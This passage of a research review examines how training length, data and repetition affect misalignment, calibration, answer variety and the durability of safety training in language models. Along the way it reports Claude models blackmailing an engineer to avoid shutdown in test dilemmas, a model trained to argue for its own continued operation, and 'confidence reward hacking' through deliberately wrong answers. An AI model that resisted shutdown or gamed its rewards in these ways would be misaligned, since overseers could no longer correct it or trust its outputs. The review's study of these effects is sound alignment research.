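They also searched for a way to train the model on the task without it learning the trait. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raise the rate, and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower loss and better alignment. The differences they found shrank as they collected more test answers, which suggests that the differences were mostly noise. No schedule clearly produced better alignment than the others at the same loss.

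This result and the coding results could both be right, although they seem to conflict. A model's score for writing insecure code can stop rising while the loss continues to fall. If misalignment follows the loss, it will seem to appear late whenever the skill is easy to learn and levels off early. A developer who stops training when the skill levels off gives up some further reduction in loss, which may have little practical value. Neither study tested this directly by plotting skill, loss and misalignment for the same run.

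Zhang and colleagues also measured how fine-tuning changed the models' internal responses to prompts. Responses to training prompts and to unrelated test prompts shifted in similar directions, and the shifts were more alike when the model had represented the two kinds of prompt similarly before fine-tuning. This resembles the similarity account of over-refusal, though here a person may see little connection between the prompts.

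*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason for some caution about all of these results. It reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and it recommends that later studies control for factors such as answer length. The models' internal representations also drifted back and forth throughout training, whether alignment was getting better or worse. A rise in misalignment between two checkpoints may therefore depend as much on the particular dataset as on the amount of training.

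### Blocking the trait and training for longer

If a few internal features carry the trait, a developer could try to hold them still during training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. Ordinary training for one epoch raised misaligned answers on general questions from 0% to 40%. (Insecure code had produced no significant effect in the same model in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, so the small models in their study were not immune in general.)

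To find the features, Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared the model before and after this training and kept features whose activity had changed most. They then tested each one by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's internal activity as it runs. A useful feature had to make the original model misaligned when they pushed it one way and improve the misaligned model when they pushed it the other way. They chose 20 features in the 20th of the model's 32 layers and trained the original model again with an added penalty:

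$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} \max\left(0,\; s_k\,(z_k - z_k^{\text{base}})\right)^2\right]$$

Here $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ in the model under training, $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activity in the original model on the same text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sign $s_k$ is $+1$ for features that rise with misalignment and $-1$ for those that fall. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the direction associated with misalignment.

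After one epoch, a fairly strong penalty on features found in the financial experiment had reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of bad advice or insecure code. The models were only slightly worse at the narrow task.

With more epochs, misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. At $\lambda = 3{,}000$ it reached about 32% after two epochs, while a penalty a third as strong had kept it to 21% in the one-epoch runs. The longer runs used a constant learning rate, set so that each epoch involved about as much total movement as a one-epoch run. But the penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so the blocked features had not come back.

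Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations:

- The features may have changed their meaning, leaving the penalty to hold down something that no longer mattered. They think this is unlikely, because the sparse autoencoder still reconstructed the model's activity accurately. That is a fairly weak check, since individual features could change their role without making the overall reconstruction worse.
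- Layers after the 20th may have learned to bring the behavior back, as the penalty doesn't reach them. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers and trained only the earlier ones, misalignment still returned, so changes to the later layers were not necessary.
- The first 20 layers may have found other ways to represent the same trait, which the chosen features didn't cover. Most of the evidence favors this.

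The best of that evidence comes from activation patching, in which researchers run two models on the same text and copy part of one model's internal state into the other. Ustaomeroglu and Qu patched the model in which misalignment had returned, replacing its layer-20 state with the original model's for each new token it generated. Misaligned answers fell to 0%, no answers were incoherent, and 2% were refusals. The later layers still had their altered weights, so those weights could not produce the misalignment by themselves.

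In another version, they replaced only the states for the prompt, not the answer. This helped more in the early layers than in the later ones, which also points to a signal that starts early. But because patching replaces a layer's entire state, it can show roughly where the signal is but not which features carry it.

To look for those features, they repeated the search on the model that had become misaligned again and found 20 new ones, with about 60% of the steering power of the original set. When they blocked a combined set of 100 old and new features, misalignment stayed lower in every epoch. This result fits the rerouting explanation, but the combined set may also have helped because it was five times as large. In their other tests, blocking more features generally reduced misalignment.

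The blocked models had learned to give bad financial advice by the end of the first epoch, so the later epochs count as overtraining. The loss still rewarded greater certainty, and further training increased it in a different way that brought the broad trait back. The ordinary model was already badly misaligned after one epoch, so these runs provide little evidence about whether overtraining causes misalignment in the first place. They suggest that a safeguard can pass its tests after one epoch and still fail after two.

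### Training a good character

Developers would like good behavior to spread in the same way, from a limited set of examples to situations nobody thought to include. The main public evidence comes from Anthropic, which trains the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional dilemmas where a model could do something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the wrong action 22% of the time, averaged over three kinds of dilemma.

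Training first on about 10,000 very similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

More data on the narrow task improved performance on that task, but training on close copies of the test did not improve the model on a separate, broader set of automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues got a better result from conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. This data was much less like the test and 28 times smaller, yet it improved the test score as much and gave the best overall result on an audit of misaligned behavior. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The misalignment rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to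 fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave.

Another experiment trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. With a large set of these, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories targeted blackmail. But the model had not fully taken on the new character, since it described its beliefs differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

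#### Why reasons might help a trait spread

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried the same idea on a deliberately trivial habit. They trained a small Qwen model to put its final answers to math problems in a box and then asked it other kinds of questions. It boxed about 10% of those answers. When each training answer also included the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box, it boxed about 95%.

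The reason itself explains only part of this. A neutral sentence that never mentioned boxes raised the figure to 62.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for it. Other filler sentences had a smaller effect, with the weakest reaching about 22%.

They then trained a related model to show concern for animals or to argue for its own continued operation. Training on answers with more explicit reasons produced the strongest self-preservation in new scenarios. Explaining a trait can apparently help it spread, whether the trait is good or bad.

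#### More steps on the same character

None of these persona experiments held the data fixed and varied only the number of training steps. Kutasov and colleagues changed the content and amount of the data, and de la Fuente and Conmy changed the wording and its source. The closest thing to a test of training length is a scaled-down run of Anthropic's usual alignment training on a smaller model, described in *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter version of the Claude study. Misalignment in the dilemmas fell slightly early in the run, and further steps on that data brought little more improvement.

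Most of the alignment data at the time was ordinary chat, while the dilemmas required the model to act on its own with software tools. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, Anthropic added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some training conversations without changing the users' requests. The model then improved faster on the dilemmas over the same number of steps, even though it never needed the tools during training. Models that were better aligned at the start of reinforcement learning also stayed better aligned throughout.

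Good behavior can also remain limited to situations like those in the training examples. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas much like those in its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Yet Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. This is nearly the opposite of emergent misalignment, in which a few thousand examples of bad code or advice can change how a model answers almost anything. The comparison is uneven because a model that already behaves well most of the time has less room to improve than to get worse. But it does suggest that developers can't rely on more training with narrow examples to spread good character, even though such training sometimes spreads bad character.

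## Confidence, calibration and variety of answers under longer training

A model can give the same answers after more training and still be more certain of them. "Confidence" can mean at least four things here, and they need not change together:

- Token probability is the probability the model gives to the words it produces.
- Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.
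- Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.
- Firmness is whether the model keeps its answer when a user objects.

The growth in log-odds described earlier is a change only in token probability. A model could put 99% of its probability on an answer, write that it is 70% sure, and give up the answer at the first objection.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

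$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers and $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It is 80% confident in 60 of its answers, of which 47 are right, and 60% confident in the other 40, of which 23 are right. Its mean confidence is 72% and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.02. After more training it gives the same answers, but its confidence rises to 97% in the first group and 92% in the second. Accuracy is still 70%, but mean confidence is now 95% and ECE is 0.25.

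Researchers often use AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE doesn't show. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence ranks the answers no better than chance. In the example, AUROC stays at 0.62 throughout because the ranking of the answers by confidence never changes.

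ECE can also improve simply because accuracy rises. If a model always reports 95% confidence and its accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, ECE falls from 0.45 to 0.25, though the model's reported confidence still doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Ten epochs of mathematics

Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The model solved 75.6% of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after three epochs and 76.4% after ten. Between the third and tenth epochs, its perplexity on the test's reference solutions rose by a factor of about 4.5. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 4 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

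Ruan and colleagues call this over-memorization. The model still reaches right answers, but it gives very little probability to valid solutions that differ from its own. They found the same pattern in other tasks, including the coding test and the chat test shown in the table. The chat test's win rate is how often a judge model preferred the model's answers over a reference model's, adjusted for length.

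| Epoch | Code: perplexity | Code: problems solved | Chat: perplexity | Chat: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 37.8% | 4.67 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1.82 | 47.0% | 2.95 | 7.6% |
| 6 | 2.58 | 50.6% | 6.67 | 11.6% |
| 8 | 3.26 | 48.2% | 12.65 | 10.1% |
| 10 | 4.08 | 50.6% | 21.88 | 10.8% |

Both scores had leveled off by about the sixth epoch, while perplexity on the chat answers more than tripled over the next four. Perplexity rose even faster on a test of hard science questions, but accuracy there never passed 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, so the result is little evidence of whether the model kept a skill.

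A lower learning rate delayed the rise in perplexity but did not prevent it. At a tenth of the rate used in the main comparison, perplexity stayed fairly low for ten epochs but reached 16 after twenty, while accuracy was still above 70%.

To look for side effects, Ruan and colleagues compared the mathematics model at epochs 3 and 10. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.145 to 0.204, and by epoch 10 the model was over 90% confident in most of its answers. Adding a harmless opening line to each problem lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points at epoch 3 and by 4.0 points at epoch 10. On six less familiar mathematics tests, average accuracy fell from 60.2% at epoch 3 to 58.1% at epoch 10.

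The variety of answers changed the most. Ruan and colleagues sampled several answers to each problem and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. This variety was 28 to 51% lower in the over-memorized versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

The evidence for the other effects is weaker. About half of the drop on unfamiliar tests comes from one multiple-choice test on which both checkpoints scored below chance, so answer format is probably part of the problem. The calibration result is based on two checkpoints of one model and uses the average token probability over a whole solution as the measure of confidence. That average can be high because the wording is predictable, even when the final number is uncertain.

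*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models for ten epochs on translation, question answering and mathematics, and checked after each epoch how well twelve confidence scores ranked good answers above poor ones. Average token probability drifted upward with more epochs, whether or not the answers had improved.

Fine-tuning made the ranking worse in 112 of 216 combinations of model, task and score, and better in 104. This near-even split may be misleading, because the changes for token probability and token entropy are almost equal and opposite, as they would be if the analysis treated high entropy as high confidence. A gain on one score would then automatically count as a loss on the other. For average token probability alone, the ranking improved in 13 of 18 pairs of model and task. Comparing the first and last epochs is a better test of overtraining, and only two of the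 216 combinations became significantly worse between them.

These two studies are consistent if long fine-tuning mostly does what it did in the worked example, raising confidence across all answers while roughly preserving their order. ECE detects that kind of change, but a ranking measure doesn't.

### Reinforcement learning on answers a program can check

Much of the older evidence compares a model before and after all of its post-training. A well-known pair of plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report shows worse calibration after post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1%. Neither comparison shows when during training calibration got worse.

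In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked a single run step by step as they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's average confidence climbed steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence error (ECE counted only in bins where confidence exceeds accuracy) rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The steady climb in confidence is stronger evidence than the change in error, because the test was a single mathematics competition with few problems. Accuracy was also still improving, so the run shows more about what happens during learning than after it.

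Such a reward allows a model to put all of its probability on one correct solution but doesn't require it. A model that splits its probability evenly between two correct solutions earns the same expected reward as one that always writes the same correct solution. Ma and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they argue that the reward forces this collapse. Since it doesn't, any explanation has to come from how training proceeds.

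Supervised training on the same kind of question can have the opposite effect on calibration. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on 500 labeled examples per task, using either SFT or reinforcement learning. SFT gave the lowest ECE in all twelve combinations of model and test set. Reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy in most of them but left confidence close to 1 on most questions. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained one model on identical data with SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO. The model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best after SFT, with an AUROC of 0.879 against 0.809 and 0.785 for the other two methods.

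These results seem to conflict with the ten-epoch mathematics runs. The likely reason is that cross-entropy loss penalizes confident mistakes only while the model still makes mistakes on its training data. Once the model has memorized the data, the loss rewards more confidence everywhere. Supervised training could therefore improve calibration at first and damage it if continued for long, but neither comparison of methods tested this by varying training length.

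### Entropy collapse

Reinforcement learning also tends to reduce the variety of a model's answers. Researchers track this through policy entropy, the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, and call a rapid fall toward zero "entropy collapse". Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, saw it in run after run and fitted performance $R$ to entropy $H$ with

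$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

According to this law, a model gains performance by using up entropy, and it can't improve beyond $b - a$, its performance when entropy reaches zero. Entropy falls because training tends to reinforce tokens that were already likely. According to a 2025 blog summary of *The Entropy Mechanism*, the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, used up 73% of the entropy and produced 76% of the eventual gain, so the rest of training added comparatively little.

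However, the trade-off isn't necessary. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and overtook that of the ordinary run. They also compared fixed bonuses of different sizes. Models that kept less entropy became more overconfident and assigned more similar probabilities to right and wrong answers. This links miscalibration to entropy more directly than a before-and-after comparison can, although the experiment varied the bonus and not the length of training.

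In another experiment, which comes closer to overtraining, Jin and colleagues updated the weights one, two or four times on each batch of sampled answers. With more updates, entropy fell faster and the training reward rose, but average accuracy on similar test problems improved by less than 1%. The models also solved fewer problems in at least one of 64 attempts, a sign that they were exploring less.

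*UloRL* (2025) attributes entropy collapse to overtraining on individual tokens. It excluded from training any token in a correct answer that the model already predicted with high probability. Entropy then rose during training in all three models tested, whereas it had previously fallen. Ruan and colleagues tried something similar in supervised fine-tuning, multiplying each token's loss by $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that token. With this weighting, ten epochs of training did little harm. Perplexity was less than half that of the ordinary run, and average accuracy on unfamiliar tests was 60.9%, compared with 58.1%.

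Other remedies act on entropy directly. *Long-MDR* (2026) returns to the last checkpoint before a collapse and resumes with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that keep their entropy also remain easier to train on later tasks.

#### When more training adds variety

The training data can matter more than the amount of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from checkpoints of Olmo 3 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" version lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by just two other models, and almost none afterwards. The "Instruct" version started from that narrowed checkpoint and regained a median of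 40% of the lost variety after further training on about 2.2 million examples from a broader set of sources.

Some loss of variety is welcome, because a model that stops giving wrong answers gives fewer different answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of instruction-following, but only 38% on a coding test.

One counterexample is hyperfitting. *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024) trained models on a very small set of texts until the training loss was nearly zero. The models' loss on unseen text became much worse, yet people preferred their output, which was also more varied. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) trained on 2,000 samples for 260 epochs. The variety of words nearly doubled by epoch 20 and usually peaked between epochs 80 and 140.

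Hyperfitting reduces repetition within one long text when the model always picks its most likely next token, while over-memorization makes several sampled answers to the same question more alike. A model could show both effects, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Restoring calibration

If training has only inflated the model's confidence, a developer can correct this afterwards with temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-odds by a constant chosen on held-out questions. In the worked example, dividing by 3 turns confidences of 97% and 92% into 76% and 69%, which cuts ECE from 0.25 to 0.06 without changing any answers.

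Rescaling a model's confidence scores can't restore their ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones once it is lost. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several passages. The model's stated confidence then had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. Raising the sampling temperature doesn't restore variety either. Ruan and colleagues sampled from their epoch-10 model at temperatures from 1 to 2, and its best answers were still worse than the best from epoch 3.

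The alternative is to reward good calibration during training. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and used the reward

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 95% earns 0.43 on average and stating 70% earns 0.49. An honest model with chance $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average, so it always gains by finding a better answer.

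| | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with calibration term | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Training with the ordinary reward lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA, the training task, because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. On other tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse. With the calibration term added to the reward, the model was nearly as accurate on HotpotQA, at 62.1%.

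Replacing the squared term with a logarithmic score, $\ln q$ for right answers and $\ln(1-q)$ for wrong ones, can make a deliberately wrong answer earn more than an honest one. A model with an even chance of being right earns about $-0.19$ on average by answering honestly, but close to zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and reports that it can occur on practical datasets.

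Researchers disagree about whether the same squared reward reduces accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that it clearly did on competition mathematics. Their own method, which rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning and cut Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.435 to 0.128.

One reason to start calibration training early is that reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values a model actually produces, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If earlier training has left a model reporting 95% confidence nearly every time, a calibration reward has few lower values to reinforce. Finished models differ a good deal in the range of values they report. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range, while nearly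 all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's values were near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

### Refusals and personas

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, code and factual questions, which have known correct answers. Refusals can be scored this way only if someone decides which prompts the model should refuse. With those labels, the model's probability of refusing can count as its confidence that a prompt is harmful. By that standard, the refusal-only training on Arabic prompts produced very poor calibration, but that training included no prompts the model should answer.

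Training on safety data can improve calibration when the data includes both safe and unsafe prompts. Yaldiz and colleagues trained models to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Supervised fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error from 0.173 to 0.039 on the dataset it trained on, and from 0.155 to 0.068 on the unseen XSTest dataset. Reinforcement learning lowered it less, to 0.107 and 0.135. So training on safety data does not in itself make a model overconfident, though labeling a prompt is a different task from refusing it.

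The closest evidence on refusals themselves is Kim and Kim's finding that models gave near-certain probability to the tokens of an opening apology. The runs they compared were equally long, which suggests that the wording of the data caused this rather than longer training.

*RefusalBench* (2025) found that models' stated confidence was better calibrated when they declined a question than when they answered it. In that study, declining meant recognizing that a supplied text didn't contain the answer. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can make models worse at recognizing when to decline. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that more strongly trained models attempt far more questions they would previously have declined.

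Firmness is the least studied of the four. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model asked to check its own work flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards, so preference training may make a model less willing to doubt itself. However, the test included no user objections, and the training data was about reasoning. The persona experiments counted how often a trait appeared, which doesn't show whether the model held to it more firmly as training continued. A direct test would have a user raise the same mild objection with several late checkpoints from one persona or refusal run, and count how often the model reconsiders, both when the objection is right and when it is wrong.

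## Whether more safety training makes safety last longer

Most models go through more training after their safety training. The developer may add another stage, or someone else may fine-tune a public copy for their own purposes. Durability is how much of a trained behavior survives this later training.

Some people expect extra safety training to make the behavior last longer, because later training has more to undo. The log-odds argument predicts a small advantage of this kind. Others expect the behavior to fade faster, because extra safety training moves the model further from its pretrained state, and the model then returns toward that state more quickly when later training works against the behavior. This faster loss is called rebound.

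### The elasticity theorem

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) formalized the idea of snapping back in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They treat a language model as a text compressor. A model that predicts a text well can store it in few bits, so the training loss on a dataset also measures how well the model compresses that dataset. They consider one model fitted to three datasets at once: a huge amount of pretraining text ($D_1$), a much smaller set of alignment examples ($D_2$), and an even smaller set of later fine-tuning examples ($D_3$).

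The theorem compares how fast the model's fit to $D_1$ and $D_2$ changes as $D_3$ grows:

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

Here $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure the fit to the pretraining and alignment data, and $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If there is 100,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, new examples disturb the alignment behavior roughly 100,000 times as much as the pretrained behavior. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, with dataset size corresponding to stiffness. The same force stretches the less stiff spring further.

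This is a reason to expect alignment to be more fragile than pretrained behavior, but not to expect more alignment training to increase that fragility. When $k$ is large, the expressions in the proof imply that each new example changes the fit to the alignment data by about $C/|D_1|$, where $C$ is a constant. The size of the alignment set cancels out, so doubling the safety data should not change the damage from each later example.

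The theorem also leaves out training order and the optimizer, because the model fits all three datasets together. The sign of $\gamma$ is inconsistent too, since the formula gives a higher value to a better fit, but the paper interprets a rise in $\gamma$ as damage. The case for rebound therefore depends on the experiments.

### Positive examples, then negative ones

Ji and colleagues tested rebound on Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B. They trained copies of each model on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples of a wanted behavior, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. In one task the wanted behavior was continuing film reviews in a positive tone, and a classifier counted the positive continuations. In the other it was answering questions safely, and a separate model scored how harmful each answer was.

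Models with more positive training started out better, fell faster over the first few negative examples, and ended up worse once the decline leveled off. This reversal is the important result, because a larger fall alone could just reflect a higher starting point. The reversal can't happen in the toy case with one adjustable number, where the model with the higher log-odds keeps at least some of its lead.

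A pull toward the pretrained state could explain a quick fall to about that level, but it doesn't obviously explain why the model that started furthest away ended up lowest. Alternatively, a model trained on 10,000 answers from a dataset may also have learned the dataset's format and subjects, which would help it learn the opposite answers from the same dataset. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on negative reviews first, which fits both explanations.

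The pattern also appeared when the second stage used DPO instead of supervised training, and in a 72-billion-parameter model, though both checks used only film reviews. Rebound was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining. Most of the models were small, and all are now old.

These experiments varied the amount of data, not the number of passes through it, so any extra training steps used new examples. Rebound is therefore evidence about larger safety datasets and may not apply to a developer who keeps training on the same data.

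They also tested what they call resistance. They saved several checkpoints during one epoch of fine-tuning and had each generate answers. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which they take to mean that returning a model to an earlier state is easier than moving it to a later one. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two losses were also measured on different texts, so the loss may have been lower simply because the earlier checkpoint's answers were easier to predict.

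#### A test of where models drift

To replicate rebound, a study would have to vary the amount of safety training and then train each model on the same opposing data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a different part of the elasticity account, the claim that later training moves a model back toward its pretrained state.

Two aligned models were fine-tuned on 3,000 harmless instructions from a set of 15,000, chosen either at random or by the size of the gradient each one produced. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 2.1% of the time before this training. Afterwards they succeeded 18.4% of the time if the examples had large gradients, 12.7% if the examples were random, and 5.8% if the gradients were moderate. The order was the same for Llama-3.1-8B.

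Training on examples with large gradients also left both models closer, by KL divergence, to their pretrained versions and further from their aligned ones. In Qwen the effect was small, with a divergence from the pretrained model of 0.14, compared with 0.15 for randomly chosen examples. These results support a drift back toward pretraining, but Bach and colleagues did not vary the earlier safety training, so the results don't show whether more of it speeds up the drift. They do show that the choice of later training data can change the damage threefold, even when all the data is harmless.

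### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found much less loss. The study used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model works through several steps with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. For example, a user asks the model to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying by how much, and the safe response is to ask rather than guess.

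Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, first to prefer safer behavior and then to prefer more helpful behavior. The persistence of safety is

$$\text{Persist}(S) = \frac{\text{Safety}(S, H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

where $S$ stands for a model trained only for safety, $H$ for one trained only for helpfulness, and $S, H$ for one trained for safety and then helpfulness. Suppose their safety scores are 2.6, 1.4 and 2.4 on the 0-to-3 scale. Persistence is then $(2.4 - 1.4)/(2.6 - 1.4)$, or about 83%. A value of 0 means that the helpfulness training erased the safety gain, and 1 means that it did no damage.

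The average was 84% at both DPO settings tested, and individual models ranged from 64% to 105%. When the order was reversed, little of the helpfulness remained after safety training, with averages of 11% and 4%.

Both results would follow if the safety training was stronger than the helpfulness training, because its effect would then survive later helpfulness training and override the effect of earlier helpfulness training. Before any of this training, one of the two judge models scored the four models at 2.2 to 2.7 out of 3 for helpfulness, so they had much less to gain in helpfulness than in safety. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective but has not ruled it out.

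The later training also only partly opposed safety, since an agent can check a patient's records before acting and score well on both measures. By contrast, every example in Ji and colleagues' second stage contradicted the first stage, so the two studies don't conflict. Plaut used only one recipe for safety training, so the study can't show whether twice as much training would have made safety last longer.

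### Repeated texts

The most direct evidence on repetition comes from training a reasoning skill. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, started with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solved about 95% of the test problems in mathematics when made to reason first. Sheikh trained three versions with LoRA on correct solutions the model had written itself. All three went through 140 updates of 32 examples each:

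- The drilled model saw 579 solutions, each about eight times.
- The once-trained model saw 4,480 solutions to different problems, each once.
- The fresh-solution model saw the same 579 problems as the drilled model, equally often, but with a new solution almost every time.

Sheikh then continued training on data that did not teach mathematics. The "harsh" stages in the table had only 20 updates, at three times the earlier learning rate. The figures are the share of problems the model solved when it had to reason first.

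| Model | Before later training | After one epoch of instructions | After harsh training on instructions | After harsh training on puzzles with bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled, about 8 passes | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Drilled, about 3 passes | 95.1% | not run | 94.0% | 92.8% |
| Once-trained | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

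The drilled model's scores before later training gave no sign of the losses that followed. The repeated texts are the remaining explanation for those losses, because all three full runs had the same number of updates and the fresh-solution model was trained on the same small set of problems.

The damage grew with the number of passes. After the harsh instruction training, the model lost about 1 point if it had made three passes, 9.5 if it had made five, and 36 if it had made about eight. In two other models, three passes were enough to cause a break in one of the harsh tests. With other sets of problems and new runs, the drilled 9B model lost between 12.6 and 61.1 points more than the once-trained one, and nothing Sheikh measured beforehand predicted the size of the gap.

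The later training had suppressed much of the model's skill without erasing it. Five updates of reasoning training recovered 98% of the performance lost in the harsh instruction stage. Twenty updates on general prompts that showed the format of reasoning, with almost no mathematics, worked just as well.

#### Why repetition might cause this

LoRA's pairs of matrices may explain part of this, because the size of each matrix scales the updates to the other. After drilling, one matrix had about twice the norm it had in the once-trained model, and later updates moved the drilled model's weights about 1.6 times as far. Sheikh suggests that repeated texts produce the same gradients on every pass, and that these add up instead of partly canceling.

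Unlike the snapping-back account, this explanation needs no special pull toward the pretrained state. A heavily trained model would lose its behavior faster because every later update is larger, whatever its direction. It could also end up with less of the behavior than a lightly trained one, though no experiment has tested this mechanism on Ji and colleagues' models.

The size of the trained matrices can't fully explain the result, even for the drilled model. Sheikh merged the matrices into the main weights and continued training with a new pair, which starts out equally small in every model. The drilled model was then unharmed by the one-epoch stage, but it still lost 9.4 points more than the once-trained model in the harsh instruction stage. This was a single run, but it suggests that repetition also makes the weights themselves somewhat fragile.

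The result may not carry over to safety. The base model could already solve these problems, and the pattern changed on a skill it lacked, multiplication in base 7. The drilled model learned that skill much less well to begin with, scoring 37.9% against 66.3% for the once-trained model. In a gentler later stage, it lost no more points than the once-trained model, and the fresh-solution model lost the most. Refusal is probably closer to the problems the base model could already solve, since most pretrained models can already refuse and safety training mainly changes when they do, but nobody has run this design on refusals.

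Mixing the original solutions into later training, at 6.25% of each batch, reduced the drilled model's loss by 89% in the harsh instruction stage and by 46% in the bare-answer stage.

### Fixed and varied refusals

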